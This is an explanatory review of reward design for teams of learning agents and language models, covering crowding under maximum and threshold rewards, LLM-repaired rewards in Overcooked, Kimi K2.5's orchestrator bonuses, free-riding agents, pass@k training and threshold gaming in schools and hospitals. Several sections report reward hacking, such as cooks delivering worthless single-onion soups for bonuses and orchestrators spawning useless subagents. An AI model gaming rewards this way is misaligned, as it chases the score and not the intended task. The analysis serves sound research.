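Under the maximum of means, crowding is also the only best allocation, but the reward rises with each agent that joins the largest group. Eight separate networks had a gain of exactly zero under this reward, so they all learned to crowd. In this game, a maximum-based reward reliably led agents to crowd, while a threshold at the size of the whole team often failed to do so within the same amount of training. The threshold kept agents from crowding because it gave no reward for partial progress, a lack that can also keep a crowded team from spreading out.

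Amir and colleagues report that more training brings the negative gains up to zero. A designer who tests a badly chosen threshold in a short training run could therefore see no crowding and conclude that the reward is safe, but crowding could then appear with longer training.

### Goal capture, tag and football

In Multi-goal-capture, two agents move on a plane with two goals and get a reward at every time step. An agent's effort toward one goal is its distance from the other goal divided by the sum of its distances from both goals. An agent standing on goal 1 therefore puts 1 into goal 1 and 0 into goal 2, and an agent halfway between the goals puts ½ into each.

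After 30 million frames (simulated time steps) with nine seeds, the gain was 0.21 ± 0.03 for the minimum of maximums and 0.12 ± 0.09 for the mean of maximums. The one-step theory predicts 0.5 for both, but it assumes that agents can choose any allocation instantly, and these agents had to travel. Separate-network agents moved far apart and took one goal each. Under the minimum of maximums, identical agents do best by standing halfway between the goals. In Amir and colleagues' example runs, the shared-network agents headed there along nearly overlapping paths, so they behaved identically but didn't crowd onto either goal.

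Three rewards that require the agents to act alike gave slightly negative gains, the lowest being −0.08 ± 0.06 for the maximum of minimums. Amir and colleagues again attribute this to separate networks learning to coordinate more slowly.

In the tag experiment, two trained chasers pursue two escapees that follow a fixed program, on a field with randomly placed obstacles. A chaser's effort on an escapee is 0 until it catches that escapee, and 1 afterward. Under the minimum of maximums, the team gets no reward until it has caught both. Chasers with separate networks went after both escapees, while chasers with a shared network concentrated on one. Because a single catch earns no reward, this crowding came from the way the chasers learned.

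Amir and colleagues count the mean of maximums in tag as another success for the theory, but the gain was 0.36 ± 1.44. With nine seeds, the standard error is about 0.48, which is larger than the gain, so the result is not clearly above zero. Under the maximum of maximums, the gain was −0.30 ± 0.15, although the theory predicts no difference. A single catch earns the full reward in this case, so the chasers with separate networks can't have scored lower because they failed to coordinate. More likely they learned the basic skill of catching more slowly, because a shared network learns from both chasers' experience and a separate network learns from only one chaser's.

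Amir and colleagues tested a larger version of tag with eight chasers and three escapees. They chose two rewards for which the theory predicts a gain from diversity and found gains of 1.243 ± 0.615 and 0.112 ± 0.084 over eight seeds. Both are several standard errors above zero, so the prediction held up in a larger team.

The football experiment tested a reward that only partly fits the theory. Two trained players start in midfield and have to deal with both the ball and a single opponent that chases it. Their reward adds an aggregated score for closeness to the ball and to the opponent to an ordinary football reward for moving the ball toward the goal and keeping the opponent away from it. The results after 120 million frames with six seeds were:

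| Outer and inner aggregators | Heterogeneity gain | Gain predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of maximums | 1.76 ± 0.72 | Yes |
| Mean of maximums | 1.18 ± 0.11 | Yes |
| Mean of means | 0.01 ± 0.07 | No |
| Minimum of minimums | −0.08 ± 0.73 | No |

The last two rows test whether football favors different roles whatever the reward. They show no sign that it does, although the spread in the last row is wide enough that a moderate effect could go undetected. In an example run under the minimum of maximums, players with a shared network either both went for the ball or both went for the opponent, while players with separate networks took one each.

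### Agents that can sense one another

Amir and colleagues tested how much sensing one another helps agents that share a network. They returned to Multi-goal-capture with the minimum of maximums and gave the agents a sensor that measures how close their teammates are, raising its range from 0 to 0.35 in the simulator's units, with four seeds. The gain from separate networks shrank as the range grew, because agents that could sense each other learned to pursue different goals with the same network.

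The measured gain therefore depends on the agents' sensors as well as on the reward. If identical agents crowd onto one task even though the reward is sound, letting them sense one another may fix the problem while keeping the faster learning that comes with a shared network.

### Searching for rewards that favor diversity

Amir and colleagues also ran the analysis in reverse and searched for rewards under which diversity pays most. Their algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), adjusts numbers that control the shape of the reward. It repeats four steps:

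1. A separate-network team and a shared-network team each play a batch of episodes under the current reward.
2. The algorithm subtracts the shared-network team's average return (its total reward over an episode) from the separate-network team's.
3. It calculates how a small change in each reward parameter would affect that difference, by differentiating through the whole simulation, and moves the parameters in the direction that increases it.
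4. Both teams train on their batches with MAPPO.

The designer can update the reward and the agents in the same iteration, or alternate between longer periods of updating each one. To search for rewards under which identical agents do just as well, the designer would move the parameters in the opposite direction.

In Multi-goal-capture, Amir and colleagues ran the search for 90 million frames with 13 seeds, once with softmax aggregators and once with power sums. Both searches started from neutral settings, a plain mean for the softmax and a plain sum for the power sum, and both made the inner aggregator more convex and the outer one more concave. According to the theory, this combination favors diversity.

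Another softmax search started from the opposite combination, with the inner parameter at −5 and the outer one at 5. The parameters had changed sign after 50 million frames, and after 100 million they were 22.95 ± 5.71 and −17.16 ± 2.43. This test used only three seeds, but the search recovered from a start far in the wrong direction, so its success is unlikely to have depended on a lucky starting point.

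The search maximizes the difference between the two teams' scores, and a reward that does this may not be a good one. Suppose there are two agents, two goals and power sums, and ignore travel time. If both exponents are 1, every allocation scores 2 and the gain is zero. Amir and colleagues limited the exponents to between 0.3 and 6, and the search moved toward 6 for the inner one and 0.3 for the outer one. With those values, two agents at separate goals still score 2, while two identical agents score 0.71 halfway between the goals and 1.23 if both stand on the same goal. The gain has risen to 0.77 only because identical agents now score less, and they now do best by crowding onto one goal. Someone who uses HetGPS to design a reward therefore has to decide first that the agents should spread out, and then train them in a way that lets them do so.

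HetGPS also requires a differentiable simulator. With one, each training iteration takes about 20 seconds instead of 15. Amir and colleagues suggest replacements for the third step when using other simulators but did not test them. They also warn that the search could oscillate without settling, though they did not see this happen.

### Tasks that need several agents at once

In the matrix game, teams struggled to learn from a reward that requires everyone to act together. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* addresses the same problem in tasks with a threshold, which it calls tightly coupled tasks. It keeps the threshold and adds a bonus for useful exploration.

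The new bonus takes the whole team's observations into account. If each agent were rewarded for seeing things it hadn't seen before, regardless of its teammates, the agents would tend to search the same places. A fixed, random neural network compresses each agent's observation to four numbers, and the algorithm joins these into one description of the team's situation. It then makes a second description in which one agent's numbers come from the previous time step, as if that agent had stayed still.

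The algorithm compares both descriptions with earlier situations from the same episode. It measures how far each one is from its k-th nearest neighbor and takes the larger distance as a radius. Then it counts how many of the agent's own past observations lie within that radius of its current observation (n_act) and of its previous one (n_cf). The raw score is

ψ(n_act + 1) − ψ(n_cf + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm.

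The score is higher when the agent's new observation fits the team's past behavior better than its old one did. To compute the bonus, the algorithm flips the sign of the score, applies a smooth function that keeps the result positive, and caps it at 5, so agents receive a larger bonus for moving somewhere less familiar. For example, the bonus is 0.31 if the new observation has nine neighbors and the old one had three, and 1.31 if those numbers are swapped. An agent's teammates affect its bonus only through the radius.

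In simulations that included the multi-rover benchmark, agents with this bonus learned faster and earned substantially higher returns than agents rewarded only for the variety of their own observations. Agents with both bonuses did better still. The advantage was especially clear in tasks that required tight coordination. These results suggest that agents can learn under a threshold if they have a reason to explore before the first success. However, the rovers still received the threshold reward, so if that reward favored the wrong allocation, better exploration would help them reach it sooner.

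### Training on one reward and scoring on another

All the experiments so far evaluated teams by the reward they trained on, or by the team reward within it. They show when diversity increases the written reward, or how quickly agents learn to earn it. Measuring the harm from a misspecified reward requires a second score that represents the intended objective and that the agents don't train on. In the matrix game, this score could be worked out afterwards from the reward, because only one kind of allocation could produce a reward of 1. In tag or football, the reward alone isn't enough to work it out, because many different behaviors can earn the same reward.

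In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) trained teams on rewards with added bonuses and judged them by the task's original reward. The bonuses are given for particular events, so the experiments don't test whether a threshold or a maximum causes misspecification, but they do show how far the training reward and the original reward can diverge.

Two of the three tasks come from Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In the layout called Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks, and one has to pass onions and dishes across it to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20. Since beginners almost never deliver one, the simulator has built-in bonuses of 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish at a useful moment and 5 for picking up a cooked soup.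 A cook can start cooking with too few onions, and the bonus for picking up the soup is the same whether or not anybody ordered it.

Teams that trained with the built-in bonuses learned to exploit this. Over 150 test episodes, they delivered 407 soups, all worthless, and 386 of those contained a single onion.

### Language models that repair rewards

Urgun and Gungor had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write the bonuses as computer code and revise them. The new part was a diagnostic module that measures the incentives a reward creates. For Overcooked, the module takes a recorded situation, such as a cook standing next to a worthless soup, and simulates one step twice, once with the cook picking up the soup and once with the cook staying still. If picking it up earns the cook more, the reward encourages a mistake. With the built-in bonuses, picking up the soup earned a reward 5 higher than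 staying still.

The language model was given these measurements and the training records, changed the code, and could test its changes in short training runs. It produced two candidates in each of two rounds. Urgun and Gungor fully trained each candidate and kept the one that earned the highest original task reward.

In the first round, one candidate made the obvious repair of penalizing both worthless actions. The team stopped making bad soup but delivered no good soup either, so its return was 0. Another candidate also gave both cooks credit when an onion went into the pot, and its return was 110.7. In the second round, a version that also credited the supply-side cook whenever the other collected a valid soup reached 128.7. When Urgun and Gungor trained new teams on this final version with five new seeds, the average return was 87.2. They had chosen the version for its high score in one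 run, so some drop is to be expected.

The module's one-step comparison could also test for crowding by measuring how a crowded agent's reward changes when it leaves. This would expose the problem with the drones' "largest s_j" reward, since a drone loses reward by leaving. But if the reward requires a threshold of two drones per site, it doesn't change when the first drone leaves, so a designer would have to simulate two drones leaving together to see the benefit.

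Urgun and Gungor compared the repaired rewards with four alternatives. The first was the task reward alone. The second, the manual reward, used the built-in Overcooked bonuses, split equally between the cooks. In the third, modeled on an earlier method called Eureka, the language model revised the reward from training statistics without any tools. In the fourth, the model had the same tools as before but no diagnostic module. The table gives the final task returns, averaged over five seeds. Asymmetric Advantages is a second kitchen layout, and foraging returns run from 0 to 1.

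| Training reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Level-based foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.704 ± 0.316 |
| Manual bonuses | 65.6 ± 32.7 | 194.8 ± 113.0 | 0.664 ± 0.215 |
| Eureka-style | 65.1 ± 15.4 | 345.3 ± 25.8 | 0.742 ± 0.330 |
| Tools, no module | 37.3 ± 36.2 | 372.1 ± 33.2 | 0.747 ± 0.212 |
| Tools and module | 87.2 ± 27.4 | 380.4 ± 37.6 | 0.882 ± 0.069 |

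The module's version has the highest average in every column, but the evidence that the module caused this is weaker than it looks from the table. In Asymmetric Advantages, the language model found much the same repair without the module. In Forced Coordination, the estimated advantage over the version without the module was about 50 points, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 93.9. After twice as much training, the intervals for the advantage over the manual, Eureka-style and no-module rewards all included zero. Urgun and Gungor also ran the search only once per condition. The five seeds measure how well one finished reward trains new teams, so we don't know how often the language model would find such a good reward again.

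The evidence about who should get the credit is much stronger. Urgun and Gungor took the repaired reward for Forced Coordination and gave all the credit for placing an onion to the cook who placed it, without changing the team's total. The average return fell by 67.7 points to 0.4, and useful onion placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The cook on the supply side no longer gained anything by passing onions and largely stopped. The manual bonuses failed in the same way when only the acting cook received them. This result applies only to learners that keep a separate reward for each agent, since a single team reward isn't divided among agents.

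The foraging task has a real threshold. Two agents of level 1 had to collect three items of level 2 within 50 steps, so both agents had to go to the same item each time. The manual reward encouraged each agent to approach the item nearest to it. This could draw the two apart, which is the opposite error to crowding.

To detect this, the module uses a common-target distance. For each item, it takes the farther agent's distance, and the smallest of these values is the common-target distance. Suppose the agents are 2 and 9 steps from one item, and both are 5 steps from another. The common-target distance is 5, from the second item. If the first agent steps toward the first item and away from the second, the common-target distance rises to 6, even though that agent is now closer to its nearest item.

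The manual reward gave an average of 0.056 for moves of this kind. The repaired reward penalized them by 0.010 and raised the reward for progress toward the common target from 0.031 to 0.086. Teams trained on the repaired reward collected all three items in 75.3% of episodes, compared with 43.3% for the manual reward and 46.0% for the task reward alone. There were only two agents and each item needed both, so bringing them together was always right. A team of four could work on two items at once, and rewarding agents for approaching one common target could then cause the crowding that a designer wants to avoid.

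## Teams of language models in training and in use

Teams of language models can crowd onto one problem even when nobody has trained them to. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 project in which 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no leader and could not message one another. An agent claimed a task by saving a small text file naming it, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another.

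### One bug for sixteen agents

This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program to compile. The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini reports that having 16 agents didn't help, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes.

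The kernel works only if the compiler handles all of its files correctly, so the test resembles a reward for the minimum over tasks. Such a reward doesn't favor crowding, but it gives no credit for partial progress. The test also gave all 16 agents the same failure to look at, and because Claude usually picked the most obvious problem next, the agents tended to choose the same one.

Carlini's solution used GCC, a compiler that already builds the kernel correctly. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down the fault.

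To see why this spreads the agents out, suppose 20 files trigger bugs and each agent tests a random 5% of all files. Each agent now faces one bug on average, instead of all 20 as in the original test, and any other given agent has only a 5% chance of facing the same one. Each agent also gets a pass-or-fail result that depends only on its own files. The D++ method gets a similar effect by adding imaginary partners to a calculation, whereas here GCC actually compiled the other files.

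Splitting the goal this way made the agents miss some bugs, because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together. The agents had to search for those pairs afterward.

Carlini did not train the agents during the project, so the case shows how a shared pass-or-fail signal affects agents while they work, not how training on a reward changes them. It is also a single project, with no second team that kept the original kernel test for comparison. Still, the same agents spread out, crowded together and spread out again as the tests changed, so the tests are the most likely cause.

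### How many agents a coding task can use

Adding more agents may not help, even when they divide the work well. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this on 200 programming tasks. In each task, the agents can run a finished program but can't see its code, and they must write a new program that behaves the same way. A lead agent hands out subtasks and combines the results. Teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much.

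The benefit of extra workers depended on their job. With a strong lead and cheaper workers, two workers that explored the program and planned the new one raised the score by 3.2% over a single agent, and 16 raised it by 7.1%. Adding workers that wrote or checked code improved the score up to a team of four, but a team of 16 scored slightly lower than a team of four. These figures come from one run at each team size.

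Samway and colleagues found that the extra code writers rarely edited the same file, so direct collisions don't explain the plateau. More planners kept learning new things about the hidden program, while more code writers split the work into more files for the lead to fit together. On a smaller benchmark that supplied an outline of each program, code writers helped most. To choose a reward with the right diminishing returns, a designer therefore has to measure how returns diminish for each kind of work.

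Letting the agents send messages while they worked did not raise the score. Teams of the two stronger models did about as well as without messages, and teams of the weakest model lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most messages were progress reports to the lead, which already received each worker's results.

### Training a model to delegate

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has trained a model to decide when to use a team. The company's paper *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator, a language model that can solve a problem itself or start other agents (subagents) and give them parts of it. Only the orchestrator learns, while the subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. They are kept fixed because a team can reach a correct answer even if some subagents did their parts badly, or a wrong one even if some did well.

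The orchestrator tended to stop delegating and do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Moonshot describes this as a local optimum, meaning that small changes in behavior don't improve the score even though a larger change would. An orchestrator that is still bad at dividing work may get worse results when it delegates, so it has little chance to learn to delegate well.

To counter this, Moonshot used a reward with three parts:

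r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf.

The first term, r_parallel, is a bonus for starting subagents, which encourages the orchestrator to try delegating before it is good at it. The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the whole task.

Such a bonus is easy to exploit. Suppose solving the task earns 1 and each new subagent earns 0.05. An orchestrator could then earn 1 by starting 20 subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism. To discourage it, Moonshot added r_finish, which rewards the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete. An orchestrator might still exploit both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks.

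Moonshot therefore reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, leaving only the task score. Until they reach zero, these bonuses can change which behavior scores best, unlike potential-based shaping. After that, the orchestrator has a reason to delegate only if delegating helps it do the task or stay within its limits.

One of those limits favored delegation. Moonshot capped "critical steps," which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group that runs in parallel. A 40-step job would take a single agent 40 critical steps, but an orchestrator that spends one step dividing it equally among four subagents would need only 11. Starting empty subagents doesn't help meet the limit, because an orchestrator that gives the whole job to one subagent and starts three empty ones would need 41.

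Moonshot reports these scores for the finished model, in percent:

| Benchmark | Single agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard research questions on the web) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark for agent teams | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The team also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster. According to Moonshot's Kimi announcement, the orchestrator can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

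The BrowseComp gain seems to overstate the benefit of using a team. A single agent scored 74.9 when it was allowed to clear old material from its working memory, which narrows the gap from 17.8 points to 3.5. Each subagent has its own memory, so part of the team's advantage probably comes from having more working memory in total. Moonshot designed its own benchmark to include tasks that benefit from dividing the work, so a large gain there is less surprising.

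These scores compare a team with a single agent, so they don't show how much each part of the reward contributed. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, points out that Moonshot has not disclosed how quickly it faded the bonuses. Moonshot also gave too little detail about the optimizer, the data and any tests of individual components for others to reproduce the training. Moonshot does report that parallel work and accuracy both kept rising during training. This would be good evidence that delegation had become worthwhile without the bonuses if we knew when they reached zero.

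Running more subagents at once does not always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents various models ran at once and how much time this saved compared with running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

Zhang reports that Moonshot's next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. The company then announced Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the K2.5 scores no longer represent Moonshot's best model.

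### Bonuses for using different tools

An orchestrator can also delegate, but always to the same helper. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained a small model called ParaManager to solve problems by calling tools and other language models, with up to four calls at once. Its reward is the sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, correct formatting, diversity and efficiency.

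The diversity score consists of two threshold rewards. ParaManager gets half a point if it averages at least 1.25 calls per round, and another half if it uses at least three different tools. These thresholds are easy to meet. Making two calls in one round and one call in each of three others meets the first, and using each of three tools once meets the second. ParaManager gets no extra reward for using a fourth tool, which limits the incentive to call tools for no reason, but it also gets none for going from one tool to two.

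This reward can still favor the wrong behavior. A correct answer that uses one tool and makes one call at a time can score 3, with full marks for everything except diversity. A wrong answer with full marks for everything except correctness also scores 3. Unlike Moonshot's reward, the formula doesn't fade the bonus during training.

The trained model used a wider range of tools. Before training, it relied mainly on an agent that solves problems by writing code. Afterward, that agent received 24.7% of calls, a reviewer 21.1%, an agent that combines several attempts 20.4% and a plain Python interpreter 18.1%. The model also divided its work almost equally among three language models after training, whereas before it had sent most of the work to one of them.

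Yuan and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the diversity bonus, and the even split among language models could also come from earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, they trained ParaManager to imitate successful examples selected so that no single tool dominated. The bonus counts different tools rather than different models, so it doesn't directly reward such a split.

Without the examples, reinforcement learning led the model to stop using tools and answer immediately, much like Moonshot's serial collapse. Most of its early tool calls failed, and the diversity bonus was apparently not enough to keep it using tools.

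Variety also seems to have helped accuracy. Across eight benchmarks, ParaManager averaged 70.5%, compared with 66.5% when it had to make calls one at a time and 65.5% when it could use only one language model. These comparisons show that parallel calls and multiple models help, but they don't show that a bonus for variety is the best way to teach a model to use them.

This kind of training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once every attempt meets both diversity thresholds, they all receive the same bonus, so it cancels out and no longer encourages more diversity. It can still penalize an attempt that drops below a threshold.

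### Idle agents and individual credit

When all the agents in a team learn from one shared reward, some may learn to contribute almost nothing. Suppose one agent solves 80% of problems whatever its partner writes. Both get an average reward of 0.8, and training doesn't push the partner to improve because its messages don't affect that average. If the reward also includes a small penalty for longer text, the partner gets a higher reward by writing less.

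Rewarding a team for its best answer on a single task can create the same problem once one agent is good. Suppose a team succeeds if either of two agents finds the answer. One agent is right 90% of the time, the other would be right 50% of the time if it tried, and their errors are independent. The second agent's effort raises the team's chance of success from 90% to 95%. If success is worth 1 and the reward subtracts more than 0.05 for that effort, the team scores higher on average when the second agent does nothing. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the penalty reflects resources the effort actually uses.

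Zhang lists this free-riding among five recurring problems in training language-model teams, but gives no figures for how common it is. Moonshot's design avoids it during training because the subagents don't learn, so they can't learn to be idle. When several agents do learn, each needs a signal that reflects its own contribution.

*COSAC* provides one for teams whose agents act in a fixed order and can see what earlier agents wrote. It estimates each agent's credit in three steps:

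1. The team makes a batch of attempts, and a simple statistical model learns to predict the team reward from the agents' choices.
2. For each attempt, the method generates alternative choices for one agent, along with the responses that later agents would give.
3. It compares the predicted reward for the agent's actual choice with the average prediction for the alternatives.

The agent therefore gets credit for its own work and for its influence on those who act after it. This resembles a difference reward, but the baseline is what the agent might have done differently rather than the agent's absence. The statistical model predicts the rewards for these alternatives, so nobody has to score them.

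COSAC was most useful for larger teams. In a simulated decision problem, teams of two lost 0.125 of the possible reward during training with COSAC and 0.116 when all agents received the same credit. Teams of ten lost 0.102 with COSAC and 0.125 with shared credit. This is expected because a shared reward gets noisier as a team grows.

The results for language models are less certain. In one test, teams of four small models answered ten science questions and were rewarded for agreeing on the correct answer. Their average reward over training was 0.721 ± 0.029 (standard error) with COSAC and 0.663 ± 0.022 with shared credit. When the reward depended on each agent's own accuracy, the averages were 0.757 with COSAC and 0.738 with shared credit, but the teams with shared credit had a slightly higher reward at the end of training.

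In another test, four models wrote programs together as planner, programmer, reviewer and finisher. The average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with shared credit, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the difference. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). In 22 of 30 runs both methods reached the same final reward, so any benefit from COSAC was mostly faster learning.

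Like difference rewards, this kind of credit can't correct a bad team reward. If the designer of the science test had wanted four different approaches, the method would only have helped the agents agree on one sooner.

### Several samples from one model

A single language model also behaves like a team when it answers the same question several times. The answers, or samples, are like agents that share a policy and receive the same input, so they can differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random.

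Most training scores each answer separately. Kimi K2.5's training, for example, generates a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training this way raises the average chance that a single answer is correct. Pass@k instead measures the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Researchers have long used it to evaluate models, and since 2025 some have also trained models on it.

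The two goals can favor different behavior. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which kind of problem it has. It answers each problem twice, choosing a method at random each time:

| Chance of choosing method A | Average success of one answer | Chance that at least one of two succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | **0.60** | 0.60 |
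| 80% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.52 | **0.76** |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If training rewards the average score of the answers, the model does best by always using method A, and it never solves the problems that need B. If training rewards getting at least one answer right, the model does best by using A 60% of the time and B 40%. With eight answers, the best mix of A and B is nearly even and succeeds on 99.6% of problems. Two agents with separate policies could solve every problem, because one could always use A and the other could always use B.

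Rewarding the average can narrow a model's answers even when two methods are equally good. Suppose that on one problem the model uses method A half the time and method B a tenth of the time. Both methods always work, and its other answers are wrong. Every correct answer gets the same reward, but A appears five times as often as B, so training reinforces it about five times as much. In a simple model that chooses directly between methods, A's lead over B keeps growing.

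Pass@k training doesn't directly reward the rarer method in this case either. If one answer succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

which depends only on the total chance of a correct answer, not on how many methods produce it. What changes is how strongly training pushes on each problem. A small increase in p raises the average by the same amount whatever p is, but it raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For eight answers, this factor is 3.8 when p is 10%, 0.06 when p is 50%, and almost zero when p is 90%. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and eases off on the others, which gives rarer methods a better chance of surviving.

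The way training divides credit among samples also matters. If all eight samples get the full reward whenever one is correct, seven wrong answers can earn as much as the right one, as idle agents in a team do. A difference reward would credit a correct answer only if the other seven were wrong. The other seven are all wrong 48% of the time when p is 10% and less than 1% of the time when p is 50%, so most of the credit again goes to solutions of hard problems.

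Pass@k is a sensible goal if something, such as a program's test suite, can identify the correct answer afterward. If the user will see only one answer and nobody can check the alternatives, the average is closer to the intended goal. In the example, using method A every time would then be right, because mixing the methods would lower the user's chance of a correct answer from 60% to 52%.

The maximum also has to be taken over answers to the same problem. Suppose instead that a model can divide two attempts between an easy problem, which it solves 90% of the time, and a hard one, which it solves 20% of the time, and the score counts only whether it solves at least one. Using both attempts on the easy problem succeeds 99% of the time, while trying each problem once succeeds 92% of the time, so the model does best by never attempting the hard problem.

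## People working to thresholds: laboratory and field studies

Teachers can also have a reason to neglect the students furthest behind if their school's rating depends on how many students pass a test. An hour spent on a student far below the pass mark probably won't change the number who pass, while an hour spent on one just below it might.

In studies of people working to thresholds, researchers can often measure the result separately from the score that people were aiming for, for example by how much each student learned or how many patients survived. Most of the simulations lack such a separate measure.

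### A pass mark in Chicago schools

Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a US law that began to affect schools in 2002, states judged each school by the share of its students who scored above a pass mark on a state test. A student who missed the mark by one point counted the same as one who missed it by forty.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied how this affected fifth graders in Chicago. The city's fifth graders had taken the same test in 2001, when little depended on the results. They used third-grade scores to predict how the 2002 fifth graders would have done under the old conditions, then compared the predictions with the actual scores at each level of earlier attainment. Students in the middle did better than predicted in reading and math. Roughly the weakest 20% did not, and the evidence of gains at the top was mixed. A similar reform by the school district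 in 1996 had also raised scores in the middle but not at the bottom.

Both comparisons are between one year and another, so some other change in the schools could have produced the gains. But in both cases, that change would have had to help students in the middle and not those at the bottom.

A simple calculation shows why effort would move this way. Suppose extra help raises a student's expected score by 2 points, and the score varies with luck on the day, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

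| Expected score without help | Chance of passing without help | Chance of passing with help | Added to the school's expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points below the mark | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 2 points below the mark | 34.5% | 50.0% | 0.155 |
| 10 points above the mark | 97.7% | 99.2% | 0.015 |

All three students learn the same amount from the help, but helping the second student adds nearly 50 times as much to the count as helping the first. If the state judged schools by their average score, it would make no difference which student got the help.

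The chance of passing follows an S-shaped curve, like the smooth thresholds described earlier, but students start at different points on it. The floor(N/L) rule for how many tasks a team can complete applies when every task needs the same effort. A school can pass more students by starting with those who need the least help. Once a student is safely above the mark, more help adds little, so the teacher turns to the next nearest student. Teachers therefore concentrate on students near the mark, and those far below it get no help.

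### Studies that disagree

Ballou and Springer (2017), in *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?*, looked for the same pattern and generally found no evidence that students near the mark gained at the expense of those far below it. States phased the law in and had some choice over which grades counted first, so the researchers could compare math scores in a grade before and after its results began to count, using data from 2002–03 to 2005–06. They found some signs that the strongest students did worse, but these were inconsistent.

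Ladd and Lauen (2009) followed North Carolina students over ten years when schools faced pressure both to get students over a mark and to improve each student's score. Students below the mark gained under both kinds of pressure, more clearly in math than in reading. There was little or no sign that schools ignored the weakest students.

The difficulty of the pass mark may explain part of the disagreement. *Measure for Measure* (Jennings and Sohn, 2014) found that educators in a large urban district did concentrate on the students closest to passing, but that the difficulty of the standard affected whether weaker or stronger students gained most on the test. In the calculation above, lowering the mark by 13 points would put the weakest student 2 points below it and make that student the most valuable to help. Teachers in two places could therefore follow the same rule and produce opposite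 results for weak students. Neal and Schanzenbach similarly concluded from Chicago that the choice of standard determines which students get the teachers' time. This doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that many schools never sorted their students this way.

Higher scores on the test used to judge schools are also weak evidence of learning, since teachers can prepare students specifically for that test. Jennings and Lauen (2016), in *Accountability, Inequality, and Achievement*, compared one district's scores on the state test with its scores on an "audit" test that was not used to judge schools. Students in schools under more pressure had higher state scores in math, but lower audit scores in both math and reading.

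### The four-hour limit in English hospitals

A target can also distort people's decisions and still do good. In 2004, England required its public hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and in 2010 it lowered the requirement to 95%. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, describe strong pressure to comply. In 2011/12, hospitals were fined $300 for each late patient in any week they missed the target, when the average payment for treating an emergency patient was $140. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

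Departures from the emergency department spiked sharply just before the four-hour target. To estimate how long patients would have waited without the target, Gruber and colleagues fitted a curve to waits under 180 minutes and over 400 minutes, where they assumed the target had no effect, and used it to fill in the range between. They estimated that the target cut the average wait in that range by 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients who left before the limit but would otherwise have waited more than four hours saved an average of 59 minutes.

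Some of this was gaming. Admitting a patient to a ward stopped the clock, and the target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%. The extra admissions brought no measurable increase in procedures or time in the hospital, so Gruber and colleagues consider them largely placeholders. They still raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

Staff also shifted their attention toward patients near the four-hour limit. When many patients were approaching it, new arrivals who were likely to need more than three hours waited longer, but those likely to leave sooner did not.

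Even so, deaths within 30 days among the affected patients fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year the reduction was about 3%. If the benefit lasted only that one year, the policy cost about $43,000 per year of life saved.

Gruber and colleagues then asked whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions had saved lives. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the more severe conditions had larger cuts in waiting time and larger falls in mortality, but no larger rise in admissions. When the wards were crowded, admissions rose less, but mortality fell by about as much as on quiet days. Both comparisons suggest that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, reduced mortality.

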